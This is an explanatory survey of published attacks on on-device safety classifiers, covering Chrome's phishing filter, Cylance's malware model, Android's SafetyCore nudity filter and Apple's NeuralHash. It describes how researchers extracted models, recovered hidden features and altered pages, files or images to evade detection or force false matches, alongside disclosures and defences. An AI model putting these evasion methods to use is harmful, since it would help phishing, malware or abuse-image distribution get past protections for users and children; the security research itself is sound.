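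*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested an attack on an actual safety filter, the "not safe for work" image detector from LAION, an organisation that publishes large image collections for training AI. When an attacker with access to the whole model altered the images, the detector's accuracy on them fell to 0%. The study attacked the detector directly rather than through an app or messaging service.

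The 2026 review by Huang and colleagues describes getting the altered input to the model as an open problem for adversarial attacks on phones in general. Attacks on filters for incoming messages largely avoid this problem because the attacker can send the picture directly, but the alteration still has to survive the messaging service's compression.

An attacker who owns the device does not need this precision. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study in which researchers changed the code that prepares images for the models, without altering the models themselves. The attack worked in 82% of 320 apps and required no knowledge of the models. All of these measurements concern images, so they are weak evidence about phishing filters or language-model safeguards, which judge web pages and text.

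## Chrome's phishing filter and Cylance's malware filter

The phishing filter in Google Chrome has the longest public record of any safety filter on users' own computers. Researchers published attacks on it in 2016, 2020 and 2023, and another group tracked its performance from 2019 to 2023. A phishing page imitates a trusted page, such as a bank's login page, to steal passwords. Chrome checks each page's address against a blocklist of known phishing sites, but the list lags behind because criminals keep putting up new pages. Chrome therefore also runs a classifier on the user's computer to judge pages that are not on the list.

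Criminals who send phishing pages study their own copy of Chrome's filter so that the pages will open without a warning on other people's computers. The potential victims want the filter to work, and there are many of them, since Chrome had more than a billion users by 2015.

### Recovering the rules

Liang, Su and colleagues described the first attack in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016). They had white-box access because Google publishes the source code of Chromium, the browser Chrome is built on, and because they could inspect the running program on their own computer.

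The filter was a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up evidence. It had 2,130 rules, nearly all of which checked for one to four features of the page's address, structure or wording. Rules typical of phishing had positive weights, and rules typical of honest pages had negative ones. The filter added up the weights of the rules that matched, adjusting some of them for how strongly a feature was present, and converted the total *x* into a score between 0 and 1:

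score = e^x / (1 + e^x)

Chrome treated a score of 0.5 or more as phishing, which corresponds to a total of zero or more. An attacker who can read such a model's weights hardly needs to compute a gradient, because the weights show how much each change would lower the total.

Google had disguised the features by storing only their hashes, codes that nobody can convert back into the original words. But anyone can compute the hash of a guess and check whether the model contains it, and the words and addresses on web pages are not hard to guess. Liang and colleagues recovered 815 of the 1,009 features, which revealed 84.8% of the rules completely and another 9.2% in part.

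The researchers then tried two methods on 100 real phishing pages, adding features typical of legitimate pages in one and removing suspicious features in the other. Each method got all 100 pages past the latest version of Chrome. An imitation of one bank's login page scored 0.9986, and adding six terms lowered its score to 0.2784. The total *x* fell from about 6.6 to about −1.

Google's developers had argued that nobody could disguise a phishing page in this way without spoiling the imitation. Liang and colleagues replied that the added words could be invisible to visitors.

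They proposed replacing the rules with a deep neural network. They thought its millions of weights would make it impossible for an attacker to work out what effect each change to a page had. They did not test this. The idea assumes that attackers must understand a model's features to exploit them, but an attacker with the gradient can follow it without understanding the features. Google later added a neural network to Chrome, and three of the same researchers helped defeat it.

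### How little an attacker needs to know

The 2016 paper does not mention any report to Google, and the filter kept much the same form for several years. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, again counted 2,130 rules and found the features still hidden by the same kind of hash. They recovered more of the features than the 2016 team, in about half the time.

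The researchers mainly asked how much of this knowledge an attacker needs. They designed one attack that used the rules and their weights, a "grey-box" attack that used only the rules, and a black-box attack that used only the page's score. The grey-box attack matters because Google retrained the weights often, so an attacker's copy might be out of date. The researchers also required an altered page to look and work exactly as before, because the 2016 method could visibly damage a page.

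The filter recognised only 305 of the 3,000 phishing sites tested. All three attacks succeeded on all 305, in less than a second per site on average, and screenshots taken before and after were identical. Knowing more about the filter mainly reduced the number of changes an attacker needed. On pages that originally scored between 0.9 and 1, the white-box attack changed fewer than two features on average, while the other two usually changed about seven. A few pages needed many more changes under the black-box attack, including seven that needed more than 500 additions each.

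Even the black-box attack depended on having a local copy. Chrome does not show users the score, so the researchers modified their copy of the browser to reveal it and read it as often as they liked. The operator of a cloud-only filter could have withheld the score. Lei and colleagues left for future work the harder case in which a black-box attacker learns only whether the page passed.

They also tried a proxy attack, testing whether pages altered to evade Chrome's filter would also fool TrafficLight, a Bitdefender browser extension that runs partly in the cloud. They knew nothing about its design. TrafficLight recognised only 32 of the 305 original pages, so they tested only the altered versions of those 32.

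| What the attacker knew about Chrome's filter | Pages that fooled Chrome | Pages that also fooled TrafficLight |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and weights | 305 of 305 | 0 of 32 |
| Rules only | 305 of 305 | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Scores only | 305 of 305 | 26 of 32 (81%) |

The attacker who knew the most about Chrome's filter did worst against TrafficLight. Lei and colleagues explain that the white-box attack made a few small changes aimed at particular Chrome rules, which would not be expected to affect another filter. The black-box attack changed more of the page, including features that any phishing filter might check. Knowing a surrogate precisely can therefore make a proxy attack less effective, unless the attacker deliberately makes more changes than are needed to evade the surrogate.

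The sample was so small that chance alone could put the true rate for the black-box attack anywhere between about 65% and 91%, and the researchers could not collect results from other companies' tools automatically. Still, the test shows that moving part of a filter to the cloud gives limited protection if attackers can study a similar filter elsewhere.

### Testing in private

When an unmodified copy of Chrome gives a page a high phishing score, it sends the page's address and features to Google. If an attacker used it to test drafts on a public website, Chrome would report the drafts that failed. With a modified copy, the attacker can test the same drafts without Google receiving anything. Because of this offline probing, the first version of a page the defender could notice is one that already gets past the filter.

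Offline probing also undermines the main defence that Lei and colleagues proposed. Their program, Pelican, compares the structure of a new page with that of recently caught phishing pages and flags it if most of an old page remains. In their test, Pelican recognised all 915 altered pages, three for each original, but it already had every original for comparison. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who perfects a page in private never publishes the original. Pelican might still catch pages built from a ready-made kit that many criminals use, because someone else's unaltered version may already be in its records.

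Their other suggestion was to remove the rules that were easiest to exploit. On ten specially made high-scoring pages, removing one group of these rules more than doubled the number of changes the black-box attack needed, from about 1,330 to about 3,000. The removal caused no new errors on 15,000 legitimate pages. Offline, though, the extra attempts would take an attacker only a little computing time.

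### The neural network

By 2023 Google had added a second classifier, a neural network that takes a screenshot of the page as input. It produces one score for harmless pages and 18 others that probably stand for frequently imitated targets, such as Microsoft, Facebook and Netflix. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), Miao, Feng and colleagues copied the network from the running browser's memory. They then rebuilt it in a form that let them compute gradients, much as Zhou and colleagues did with models from Android apps.

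The researchers collected 135 real phishing pages that the network recognised and altered each one so that the network no longer recognised it. Altering a page took 10.7 minutes on average without a graphics processor, and the slowest took about an hour and a half. They hosted the pages on their own server and opened them in a modified browser, partly to keep the altered pages from leaking out.

Using the gradient took only about a minute and a half of that time. Chrome shrinks each screenshot to 48 by 48 pixels before classifying it, and the researchers had to work out which changes to the full-size page would produce the right small picture. They knew exactly how Chrome resized the screenshots, so this step mainly added time.

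The changes had to be visible to the network, so a visitor could see them too. Miao and colleagues showed altered and original pages to 23 computer science students for five seconds each and asked them to point out anything abnormal. The students correctly located the changes on 34% of the altered pages, but also reported changes on 33% of the originals. People opening a link from an email are not looking for such flaws and would probably notice fewer.

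The older classifier was still running, but only 20 of the 135 pages needed further changes to get past it. The researchers used the 2016 method on those 20, and it still worked.

Two defences did well in preliminary tests. After the researchers retrained the network on 50 of the altered pages, it detected all of the other 85. Filtering fine noise out of the screenshot restored detection of 92 of the 135 (68%). Neither test included an attacker who adapted to the defence, and the researchers do not report how many legitimate pages the improved versions would flag. An attacker could copy the retrained network and run the attack again, which would take about ten minutes a page. Miao and colleagues expect such responses and recommend that Google keep retraining the network. Like the 2016 paper, theirs does not mention any report to Google.

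### The filter in everyday use

Most criminals may not need any of these techniques. About nine in ten of the phishing sites that Lei and colleagues collected got past the classifier unaltered. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, also found low detection rates when they followed Chrome's filter through several versions. In May 2020 they opened 300 phishing sites, and on about a third of them the classifier never ran, often because the model had failed to load. It flagged 14% of the pages that it did score. (The paper also reports a test of 100 sites that month in which the classifier caught only 4%.)

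Some pages escaped detection because Chrome's feature extraction timed out. The researchers confirmed that an attacker could cause the timeout deliberately. This attack requires no knowledge of the model's weights, and a more accurate model would not prevent it.

These rates are for the rule-based classifier alone, and the blocklist catches some of the pages it misses. Pourmohamad and colleagues did not measure false positives, but Lei and colleagues cite a comparison of 14 tools in which Google's filter had the highest accuracy and the lowest false-positive rate. Google may have accepted many missed pages to keep false alarms rare, since frequent warnings on honest sites would be unacceptable in a filter that runs in billions of browsers.

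The local filter also helps Google find new phishing sites. In April 2023, when Pourmohamad and colleagues ran their last experiment, Chrome's standard setting was to download both models and their thresholds from Google and score pages locally. When a score was high enough, Chrome sent the page's address and features to Google's servers. If the servers also classified the page as phishing, Google added it to the blocklist, which Firefox and Safari use as well. Under the optional Enhanced Protection setting, Chrome also sent Google the address of any page that was not on a local list of safe sites, and Google checked it immediately. This moved more of the work to a server, but it gave Google more information about which pages people visited.

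Published accounts differ on when the user sees a warning. According to Pourmohamad and colleagues, Chrome warns the user immediately, while it reports the page. Miao and colleagues write that when the rule-based classifier flags a page, Chrome blocks it only if Google confirms the finding. A second check on a server can correct a local false positive, but it doesn't help against a successful sender attack, because a page that scores low locally is never reported. The user gets no warning, and other people lose the protection a report could have given them.

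To test this reporting, Pourmohamad and colleagues put up harmless imitations of phishing sites and visited them in Chrome. In May 2020, they did not report 175 of the sites to Google themselves, and only one of those reached the blocklist within a week. They told Google in February 2021. Google agreed with the findings and said it was working on improvements, but the problem remained that July. By April 2023, with the image classifier in place, the results were much better for ordinary login pages. The table shows how many of the 35 sites in each group reached the blocklist within seven days.

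| Type of test site | Standard protection | Enhanced protection |
|---|---|---|
| Login page, shown to every visitor | 18 in one group, 16 in another | 23 |
| Login page, hidden from automated checks | 1 | 3 |
| No login form at first | 0 | 0 |

None of the sites reached the list in the first half hour, and only about 10% did in the first hour. Earlier research cited in the paper found that 75% of victims visit a phishing page before it is on a blocklist.

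The second row shows a weakness of server-side checks. Criminals often use cloaking, showing harmless content to anyone who looks like an automated checker, so Google's server may visit a reported page and find nothing wrong. A classifier in the browser checks the page the victim sees, and moving all the checks to a server would lose this, one of the local filter's main advantages.

Of the four studies, only this one describes an exchange with Google. Google added the image classifier after that exchange, but there is little evidence of which changes, if any, it made in response to the published attacks.

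### Cylance's bias towards one program

Cylance, owned by BlackBerry, sold antivirus software that used a neural network to judge whether a program file was malicious. A model on each customer's computer scored files, and Cylance also ran a scoring service in the cloud. On July 18, 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it had found a simple way to evade the model.

Skylight had reverse-engineered the product and found that its model was strongly biased in favour of one harmless program. Adding text from that program to a malicious file could make the file look safe, without any changes to the malware's own code. According to SecurityWeek, the score often moved from −900 (clearly malicious) to 900 (harmless). Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, suggests that the developers had taught the model to ignore this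 program, perhaps because it had caused too many false alarms. If so, an exception meant to reduce false alarms gave attackers a way to get malware past the filter.

CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, warned that a remote attacker could get past the product. As with Chrome, the attacker could study one copy, then send malware to other customers. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, includes a statement in which Cylance said it learned of the flaw on July 18, the day Skylight published its findings. By then Skylight had tested hundreds of malicious files, evidently without Cylance noticing.

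Sources disagree on the success rate. Skylight tested 384 malicious files and reported a rate close to 90% in its own summary, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. SecurityWeek gives more than 83%, Loeb 84% and CERT/CC about 85%. Cylance measured 50% in its own tests, according to CERT/CC. Nobody has published an explanation of the difference, though Cylance may have used different files. CERT/CC considered the dispute unimportant in practice, because at either rate an attacker would need little effort to find a file that worked.

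Skylight described its method as a "universal" bypass. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) rejected the word, saying that the method got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. Skylight seems to have meant that the same kind of addition worked on most malicious files, so an attacker did not have to design a new one for each. BlackBerry Cylance seems to have been describing the whole product, which had other protections besides the file classifier, such as monitoring programs' use of memory. Skylight's figures measure how often the classifier failed, not how often an infection would have succeeded.

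Cylance added checks for manipulated features, adjusted the model to detect when certain features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected these changes to stop the particular text that Skylight had used and to make similar attacks harder, but it thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the filter by manipulating the remaining features. It based this on experience with neural networks in other fields, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence about whether the structure of program files made them harder to manipulate. It advised customers to scan files elsewhere too, for instance on an email server, and developers to keep using traditional methods, such as signatures of known malware, alongside machine learning. Skylight also favoured combining methods.

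### The cloud copy gets repaired first

BlackBerry Cylance had fixed its cloud scoring by July 21, three days after Skylight's announcement. The company said that new software for customers' computers would follow over the next few days, and SecurityWeek reported the same order of repairs. But CERT/CC wrote in its August 1 notice that affected products that had connected to Cylance's services since July 21 should already have applied the patch. This is hard to reconcile with the company's statement, unless CERT/CC was using the date of the cloud repair for both repairs.

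Some customers seem to have waited much longer, judging by the release notes for Dell Threat Defense, a product based on Cylance's software. On August 14, Dell released a fix for a flaw that let files bypass the local scoring engine. A new model with extra protection against tampering followed on September 18. The notes do not mention Skylight, so the connection is an inference from the dates and descriptions. If the inference is right, these customers got the first local fix 27 days after the announcement and the new model after 62.

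Customers who could not turn on automatic updates had to ask Dell for a separate package. Even the September update did not rescore files that the software had previously rated safe, so malware that had evaded the old model could have kept its safe rating.

The order of repairs mattered more because Skylight published without warning Cylance first, which Loeb calls irresponsible. With advance notice, Cylance could have updated many customers' computers before criminals knew about the flaw. It would have needed much less notice if the filter had run only in the cloud, but then the filter could not have scored files on computers without a connection, and Dell's notes show that the product had a mode for those.

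Chrome avoids part of this delay because its models, like Scam Alert's, download separately. Until September 2020 the rule-based classifier's threshold was fixed in the browser's code, but since then Google has been able to change it along with the model. Yet the 2016 method still worked in 2023. Rapid delivery helped little while Google had no version that resisted the attack, and each new model it sends to users also reaches attackers who want to study it.

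## SafetyCore, Android's nudity filter

SafetyCore is an Android service that checks pictures for nudity on the phone itself. Google Messages, a texting app that more than a billion people use every day, uses it to blur suspected nude pictures before the recipient sees them. Google announced these Sensitive Content Warnings in October 2024 (Google, 2024) and released the first version of SafetyCore on November 7.

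When the warnings are on, Google Messages uses SafetyCore to classify each incoming picture. If the model detects likely nudity, the app blurs the picture and shows a warning that lets the recipient read advice, block the sender's number or open the picture anyway. The app runs the same check before its user sends or forwards a picture, so both phones may check the same picture.

Google runs the model on the phone to keep encrypted messages private between sender and recipient, and it receives neither the picture nor the result. Google can learn from the phishing pages that Chrome reports, but not from the nude pictures that SafetyCore catches or misses.

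### Which apps use it, and who can turn it off

Many people first heard of SafetyCore in February 2025, when they found it on their phones without having installed it. Kaspersky's *Google forcing Android System SafetyCore on users to scan for nudes* put the number of installations at more than a billion. In The Hacker News's *Android SafetyCore* (2025), a Google spokesperson said that the service classifies content only when an app requests it, and the company denied that SafetyCore does any client-side scanning. Whether it does depends on how the term is defined, but SafetyCore does not report users to anyone, unlike the software that *Bugs in our Pockets* criticises. Users who object to SafetyCore can remove it by following the instructions in PetaPixel's *Google Android Feature That Scans All of Your Photos* (2025).

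The warnings came later than the service. They began rolling out in August 2025, according to Android Authority's *Google Messages will now ensure you don't get unwillingly flashed in videos* (2025). The site had earlier reported that some Google Messages beta users had them in April.

Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* names only Google Messages as an app that uses the service. But in September 2026 Siddiqui and AssembleDebug found unreleased code that would connect SafetyCore to Android's Photo Picker, the screen through which many apps let people choose pictures to share. Those apps could then warn users who select a nude picture, or perhaps stop minors from sending it. A copy of the model would also become more useful to attackers, because a picture altered to fool the model might get past the check in every app that relied on it.

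The settings depend on the user's age and on whether a parent supervises the account, as Google explains on its help page for the warnings.

| User | Default setting | Who can turn the warnings off | Can the user view or send the picture anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Off | The user | Yes |
| Unsupervised teenager (13 to 17) | On | The teenager | Yes |
| Supervised child | On | A parent | Yes |

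According to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*, a supervised child cannot turn off the warnings or uninstall SafetyCore, but can still open or send a flagged picture after seeing the warning. Google calls the warning a "speed bump". Apple is stricter with children under 13, who may need a parent's passcode to see a blurred picture.

### What the Skyld researchers demonstrated

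In September 2025, researchers at Skyld, a French security company, published a study of SafetyCore's image model. They took the role of an attacker who has an Android phone and wants to fool the filter.

They copied the model from a phone and converted the copy into a form that let them compute gradients, as Zhou and colleagues had done with most of the models in their collection. Using the gradients and a generic method, they slightly changed three harmless pictures until the copied model classified them as explicit. They then sent the pictures to an Android device, where Google Messages blurred all three and warned of possible explicit content.

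Skyld's pictures were sent through a real messaging app, which may have processed them, and the filter on the receiving device made the same mistake as the copy. Most laboratory attacks, including the one on LAION's detector, do not include this step. The result is consistent with the researchers' statement that all Android devices share one model, although such a test cannot establish this for every phone.

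### What they inferred

The three pictures show that the attack can work, but not how often, and the researchers give no success rate over a larger set. Even if they tried only these three, a method that works half the time would succeed on all three one time in eight.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not show a nude picture getting past the filter, which is the failure that matters most. They write that the attacker uses the same method in either direction and only has to choose the model's output. This is right in principle, but the amount of change needed may differ. A picture that the model scores as clearly explicit could start much further from the threshold than the three harmless pictures did, and the alteration might then become visible.

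Other experiments make the inference plausible. The direct attacks on deepfake detectors nearly always worked, and they went in the harmful direction, making fakes pass as genuine. An attacker with SafetyCore's gradients could therefore probably get some nude pictures through. But the Skyld researchers conclude that an attacker can get any picture past the filter, and their three false positives do not support so broad a claim.

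The study acknowledges that an attack could fail because image compression would remove part of the alteration, but it did not measure how often altered pictures survive compression. It also acknowledges that a new version of the model might classify the old adversarial examples correctly.

The researchers also tried model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to reconstruct what its training data looked like, but the attempt soon collapsed without producing anything useful. Success would be serious for a nudity filter, because its training pictures presumably include real people. The researchers suggest that the pictures in each category were too varied to have a common appearance, and that the model's categories shared too many features. One failed attempt is only weak evidence that the training data is safe.

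The researchers also considered backdoors but did not test one. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds specially prepared pictures to the training data so that the model learns to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears. A backdoor could survive an update if those pictures stayed in the training data. But the researchers saw no sign that Google trains the model on users' pictures, and thought it unlikely because the classification happens on the phone. A server-side filter trained on the pictures it received would be more exposed to this attack.

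### Skyld's business and Google's response

Skyld has a commercial interest in the subject. It advertises protection for on-device AI against reverse engineering (EuroQuity, *Skyld*) and lists software licensing as its business model (b2match, *MWC Open Innovation Challenge 2026*). On October 1, 2025, within weeks of the study, Nemitz (2025) reported in *Skyld with 1.5 million euros seed* that investors had put €1.5 million into the company.

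This is a reason to be careful with the researchers' broader conclusion that an attacker who obtains the model can fairly easily make the protection ineffective, though not a reason to doubt that Google Messages blurred the pictures. Skyld sells technology that makes models harder to copy, which would hinder an attacker who needs the model's gradients but wouldn't stop a recipient from choosing to open a blurred picture.

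Google appears not to have responded publicly to the study. Its statement to The Hacker News came about seven months earlier, and the one PetaPixel quoted in October 2025 was about why SafetyCore installs itself. Google acknowledges on its help page that the warnings may miss nudity or flag pictures that contain none.

The clearest change since the study came on October 6, 2025, when Google extended the warnings to videos. The researchers had tested only still pictures. It is not publicly known whether the video check uses the model they copied, or whether Google has changed that model since. Google's release notes for system services list no changes to SafetyCore or the warnings from January to early June 2026. APKMirror's *What's new in Android System SafetyCore 1.0.897180382* describes a new version of the package from May 2026, but that version may contain the old model. Anyone outside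 Google would therefore have to repeat the test to know whether the three pictures still trigger the blur.

### A recipient who wants the filter off

The recipient has the least need for this research, because even a supervised child can open the picture after the warning. An adversarial example would also hardly help the recipient, because someone has to alter the picture before it arrives.

A server-side filter could take the choice away by blocking the picture before it reached the phone, and neither changing a setting nor tampering with the app would bring it back. But a company can also enforce a stricter rule on the phone itself, as Apple's passcode requirement shows. The filter's location matters once the rule is strict enough to give the phone's user a reason to tamper with the filter. This could become a practical problem in the UK, where the government plans to make Apple and Google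 block nude images on children's phones, according to The Next Web's *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (2026).

Moving the filter to a server would be worse for an adult who turned the warnings on. That person wants the filter to work and has no reason to attack it, so they would not benefit from the extra enforcement. The provider would also have to examine every picture they receive, including nude pictures from a partner that they wanted to see.

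### A sender who wants a picture to pass

The copied model is much more useful to a sender, who cannot remove the blur on the recipient's phone. If the sender alters a picture so that the recipient's phone fails to detect the nudity, the picture appears without a blur, and the recipient sees neither the advice nor the prompt to block the number.

The attack is useful mainly against adults who turned the warnings on and against teenagers and children, who have them on by default. A missed detection is likely to matter most to these groups. The attack is unnecessary against adults who left the warnings off, because their phones would show the original picture anyway.

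At the time of the study, a sender could get around the filter much more simply by sending a video, which the filter did not check. Google closed that gap about a month later. A vendor could put a lot of work into protecting a model and still leave a whole type of content unchecked.

Of the three parties, the sender would lose most from a server-side filter, because Google could see failed attempts to evade it and close the sender's account. But if Google kept a similar model on phones, senders could still use it to develop pictures meant to evade the filter.

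Checking pictures on a server would reduce privacy for everyone who sends them, almost none of whom are attackers. In an end-to-end encrypted conversation, the provider would need access to content that encryption is meant to keep from it. In 2024 Google described end-to-end encryption as available between Google Messages users, so a server could check some other conversations without breaking encryption, but it would still have to inspect private pictures.

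As a compromise, the phone could classify the picture and send Google only the result. Google could then notice an account whose pictures kept triggering warnings on strangers' phones. But it would also learn which couples exchange nude pictures, which the present design avoids. The reports would also miss successful adversarial examples, because a picture that evades the filter triggers no warning. They would mostly expose senders who had not tested their pictures against the filter first.

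### A prankster who wants harmless pictures blurred

The prankster's attack is the one the Skyld researchers carried out. A single false alarm does little harm, because the recipient can open the picture and see that it is innocent. Repeated false alarms could do more harm, because people who keep finding ordinary photographs behind the blur may turn the warnings off or get used to tapping through them without reading. The filter will then not protect them from a real nude picture.

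A prankster could also post an altered picture online for others to share, much like the attacker in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. If someone with the warnings on tried to forward the picture, Google Messages might tell them that it seemed to contain nudity. They would have no way of knowing that someone had tampered with it.

One advantage of a server-side filter here is that the provider might notice many unconnected people sending the same picture, see that it was harmless, and correct the error for all of them at once. Google cannot do this with SafetyCore because it cannot see the false alarms.

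On the other hand, the provider would know whose account its filter had flagged, and it might have an employee look at the picture or restrict the account while it investigated. SafetyCore never sends its results off the phone. This helps a sender who is probing the filter, but it also protects the prankster's victims from the consequences of a mistaken result.

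## NeuralHash, Apple's image-matching model

In August 2021 Apple announced a system that, unlike SafetyCore, would have reported what it found. Software on the iPhone would compare the owner's photographs with a list of known child sexual abuse images, and Apple would report people whose accounts contained enough matches. Before Apple dropped the plan, outsiders had copied NeuralHash, the system's image-matching model, and shown that they could fool it.

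NeuralHash recognises copies of pictures on a list but cannot tell what a new picture shows, so it would miss a newly made abuse image. In a review of the system's threat model, Apple (2021) stressed that NeuralHash "is not an ML classifier" and had not been trained on abuse images. This distinction matters less for a threat model, because NeuralHash contains a neural network and, together with the list, gives a yes-or-no answer about a piece of content. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute its gradients, as with a nudity filter. Unlike the nudity filters, Apple's system divided the decision between the phone and Apple's servers.

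### From a picture to 96 bits

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. With a cryptographic hash, changing one pixel produces an unrelated code, so a list of such hashes finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash gives similar-looking pictures the same or nearly the same code, so it can recognise a picture that someone has resized or compressed. Perceptual hashes are also easier to forge, according to *Perceptual versus cryptographic hashes for CSAM scanning* on the security blog Educated Guesswork. An attacker who knows the algorithm can alter a harmless picture until it has a chosen hash.

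NeuralHash first shrinks a picture to 360 by 360 pixels. A network with 1.8 million weights turns it into 128 numbers that describe its visual features. The software then computes 96 weighted sums of those numbers, y1 to y96, and keeps only their signs:

bit i = 1 if yi is above zero, otherwise 0

Similar pictures have similar features, so most of their sums have the same signs. But a slight change can flip the sign of a sum close to zero, and the gradient shows which pixels to alter to cause that change.

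### How Apple planned to use it

The phone would check only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage, so anyone could avoid the check by turning that service off. Each phone would hold an encrypted list containing only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments.

The encryption would hide the result of each comparison even from the phone. The phone would send a "safety voucher" with every upload, an encrypted package containing the result and a small copy of the picture. Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching pictures only once an account had passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches. Until then, dummy vouchers would stop Apple from counting the matches. After an account passed the threshold, Apple would check the small copies against the list with a second, secret perceptual hash. Apple's staff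 would look at the pictures that matched both times. If they confirmed the finding, they would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports.

Apple had compared 100 million innocent photographs with the real list and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million when it chose the threshold, and aimed for less than one chance in a trillion of wrongly flagging an account. If errors are independent, a library of five million photographs would contain five false matches on average, and the chance of reaching the threshold of 30 would be about three in 100 trillion, which meets Apple's target.

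Errors may not be independent, though. Privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis, quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) on Michael Tsai's blog, pointed to bursts, in which a phone takes many nearly identical frames in quick succession. If one frame matched by mistake, others from the same burst might too.

### August 2021

Schneier on Security's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) reported on August 18 that Apple had already put a version of NeuralHash into iOS 14.3. That day, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a way to run the model outside Apple's software. Within hours, someone produced a collision, two different pictures with the same hash.

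Such a pair is harmless in itself, because the hash the two images share doesn't have to be on Apple's list. Framing someone requires an image that matches a particular hash. Cryptographers call this a second preimage, and it is generally harder to find. *Bugs in our Pockets* reports that anonymous developers had made several second preimages within 48 hours of the model's publication.

In *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*, Apple told Motherboard that the copied model was a generic version and not the final one. It also said that it had never meant to keep the algorithm secret, since researchers were supposed to be able to inspect it, and that its servers would check any matches with the second, non-public hash.

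Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told Motherboard that he expected the final version to have collisions too. Apple never activated the system, so nobody could test his prediction. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute agreed with Apple on secrecy. He thought attackers could use forced matches only to annoy Apple's reviewers, and only until the company learned to filter them out. Ryan Duff, a longtime iPhone researcher, was more concerned and said that an attacker might send someone a picture that registered as abuse material.

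In Schneier on Security's *More on Apple's iPhone Backdoor* (2021), Bruce Schneier doubted that the second hash was part of the original design, because the first specification did not mention it. According to Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, Apple had disclosed the second hash the week before the collision. Apple therefore did not invent it afterwards as an excuse, though it may well have added it after the first announcement.

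Other critics' main objection did not depend on collisions. Researchers at Princeton had built a similar system and concluded that it was dangerous even if it worked, because a service could swap in a different list without its users knowing. *Bugs in our Pockets* describes an earlier filter with a hidden purpose, Green Dam, which China required on new PCs from 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. Apple's rule about two governments and its promise to publish a fingerprint of each list were meant to prevent this kind of misuse. They would have made a secret change to the list harder, but users would still have depended on Apple to refuse an open demand.

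### Evading a match and forcing one

In an evasion attack, someone alters a listed abuse image so that it no longer matches. This is an owner attack if they keep the image in their own account. If they distribute it to others who want it, the attack resembles a sender attack, except that the recipients are accomplices and the victims are the children in the pictures. In a framing attack, someone alters a harmless picture so that it matches, then gets it into another person's library.

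Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, tested both with ordinary photographs. They had full white-box access because they had copied NeuralHash from a Mac and rebuilt it so they could compute gradients. The rebuilt model matched another extracted copy almost exactly, with hashes that differed by a single bit across 100,000 pictures.

In the evasion test, three variants of the attack changed the hashes of 98% to 100% of 10,000 pictures, with alterations that were hard to see. The researchers counted a change of one bit out of 96 as a success. It is unclear whether one bit would have been enough to evade Apple's system, because *Bugs in our Pockets* describes it as requiring identical hashes, while later researchers read Apple's documents as allowing near matches. Even a rule that allowed near matches would have given little protection,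 because Struppek and colleagues could also change more than half of the hash bits for every picture they tried, with only slightly more visible damage.

Some everyday edits, which require no access to the model, also changed the hash considerably. Keeping NeuralHash secret would therefore not have prevented all evasion, but it would have made it much harder to find nearly invisible alterations that change the hash.

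To test forced matches, the researchers made a stand-in for Apple's list from the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs. They then altered each of 10,000 other pictures to match the closest hash on this list, and succeeded with 90.8% of them. Forcing a match took about 1,190 rounds of adjustment on average, while changing one bit of a picture's hash took about five. Most of the altered pictures had patches of colour, some conspicuous and many barely noticeable.

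Framing a real person would have been harder. The researchers could choose among more than 20,000 targets, but an attacker would know only the hashes of abuse images that they possessed or that someone had leaked. The attacker would also have to get about 30 altered pictures into the victim's iCloud library. The experiment tested only NeuralHash, but Apple would also have checked the pictures with the second hash and a human reviewer.

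### False matches without an attacker

The third harm is natural error, in which two unaltered pictures happen to share a hash or two copies of one picture get different hashes. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reported how often this happens. Using only black-box access, they ran a copy of NeuralHash from an iPhone on two public collections, one of celebrity faces and one of pictures without people, and looked for matches.

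A 96-bit hash has 2^96 possible values. Any two pictures in a collection can collide, and N pictures form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so an ideal hash should produce its first collision when N is near the square root of the number of possible values. For 96 bits, that is 2^48, or about 281 trillion pictures. Among the faces, the first collision between clearly different pictures came after about 2^16 (65,536) pictures, roughly four billion times sooner.

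The cause is that faces do not make full use of the 96 bits. In an ideal hash each bit is 1 for half of all pictures. For faces, 30 of the bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time. If a bit is 1 for a share p of pictures, two pictures agree on it with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is smallest, at one half, when p is one half. Lopsided bits thus make agreement more likely, but this effect alone would bring the first collision forward only to about 12 trillion pictures. The rest of the gap must come mainly from bits that vary together, so that knowing some of them helps to predict others. On faces, NeuralHash behaved like an ideal hash of only 31 bits.

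Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 12 false matches among 202,599 faces and none among the same number of pictures without people. When they blurred the faces heavily, the number of false matches rose to 270. People who distribute abuse images sometimes use blurring to hide the abusers' identities.

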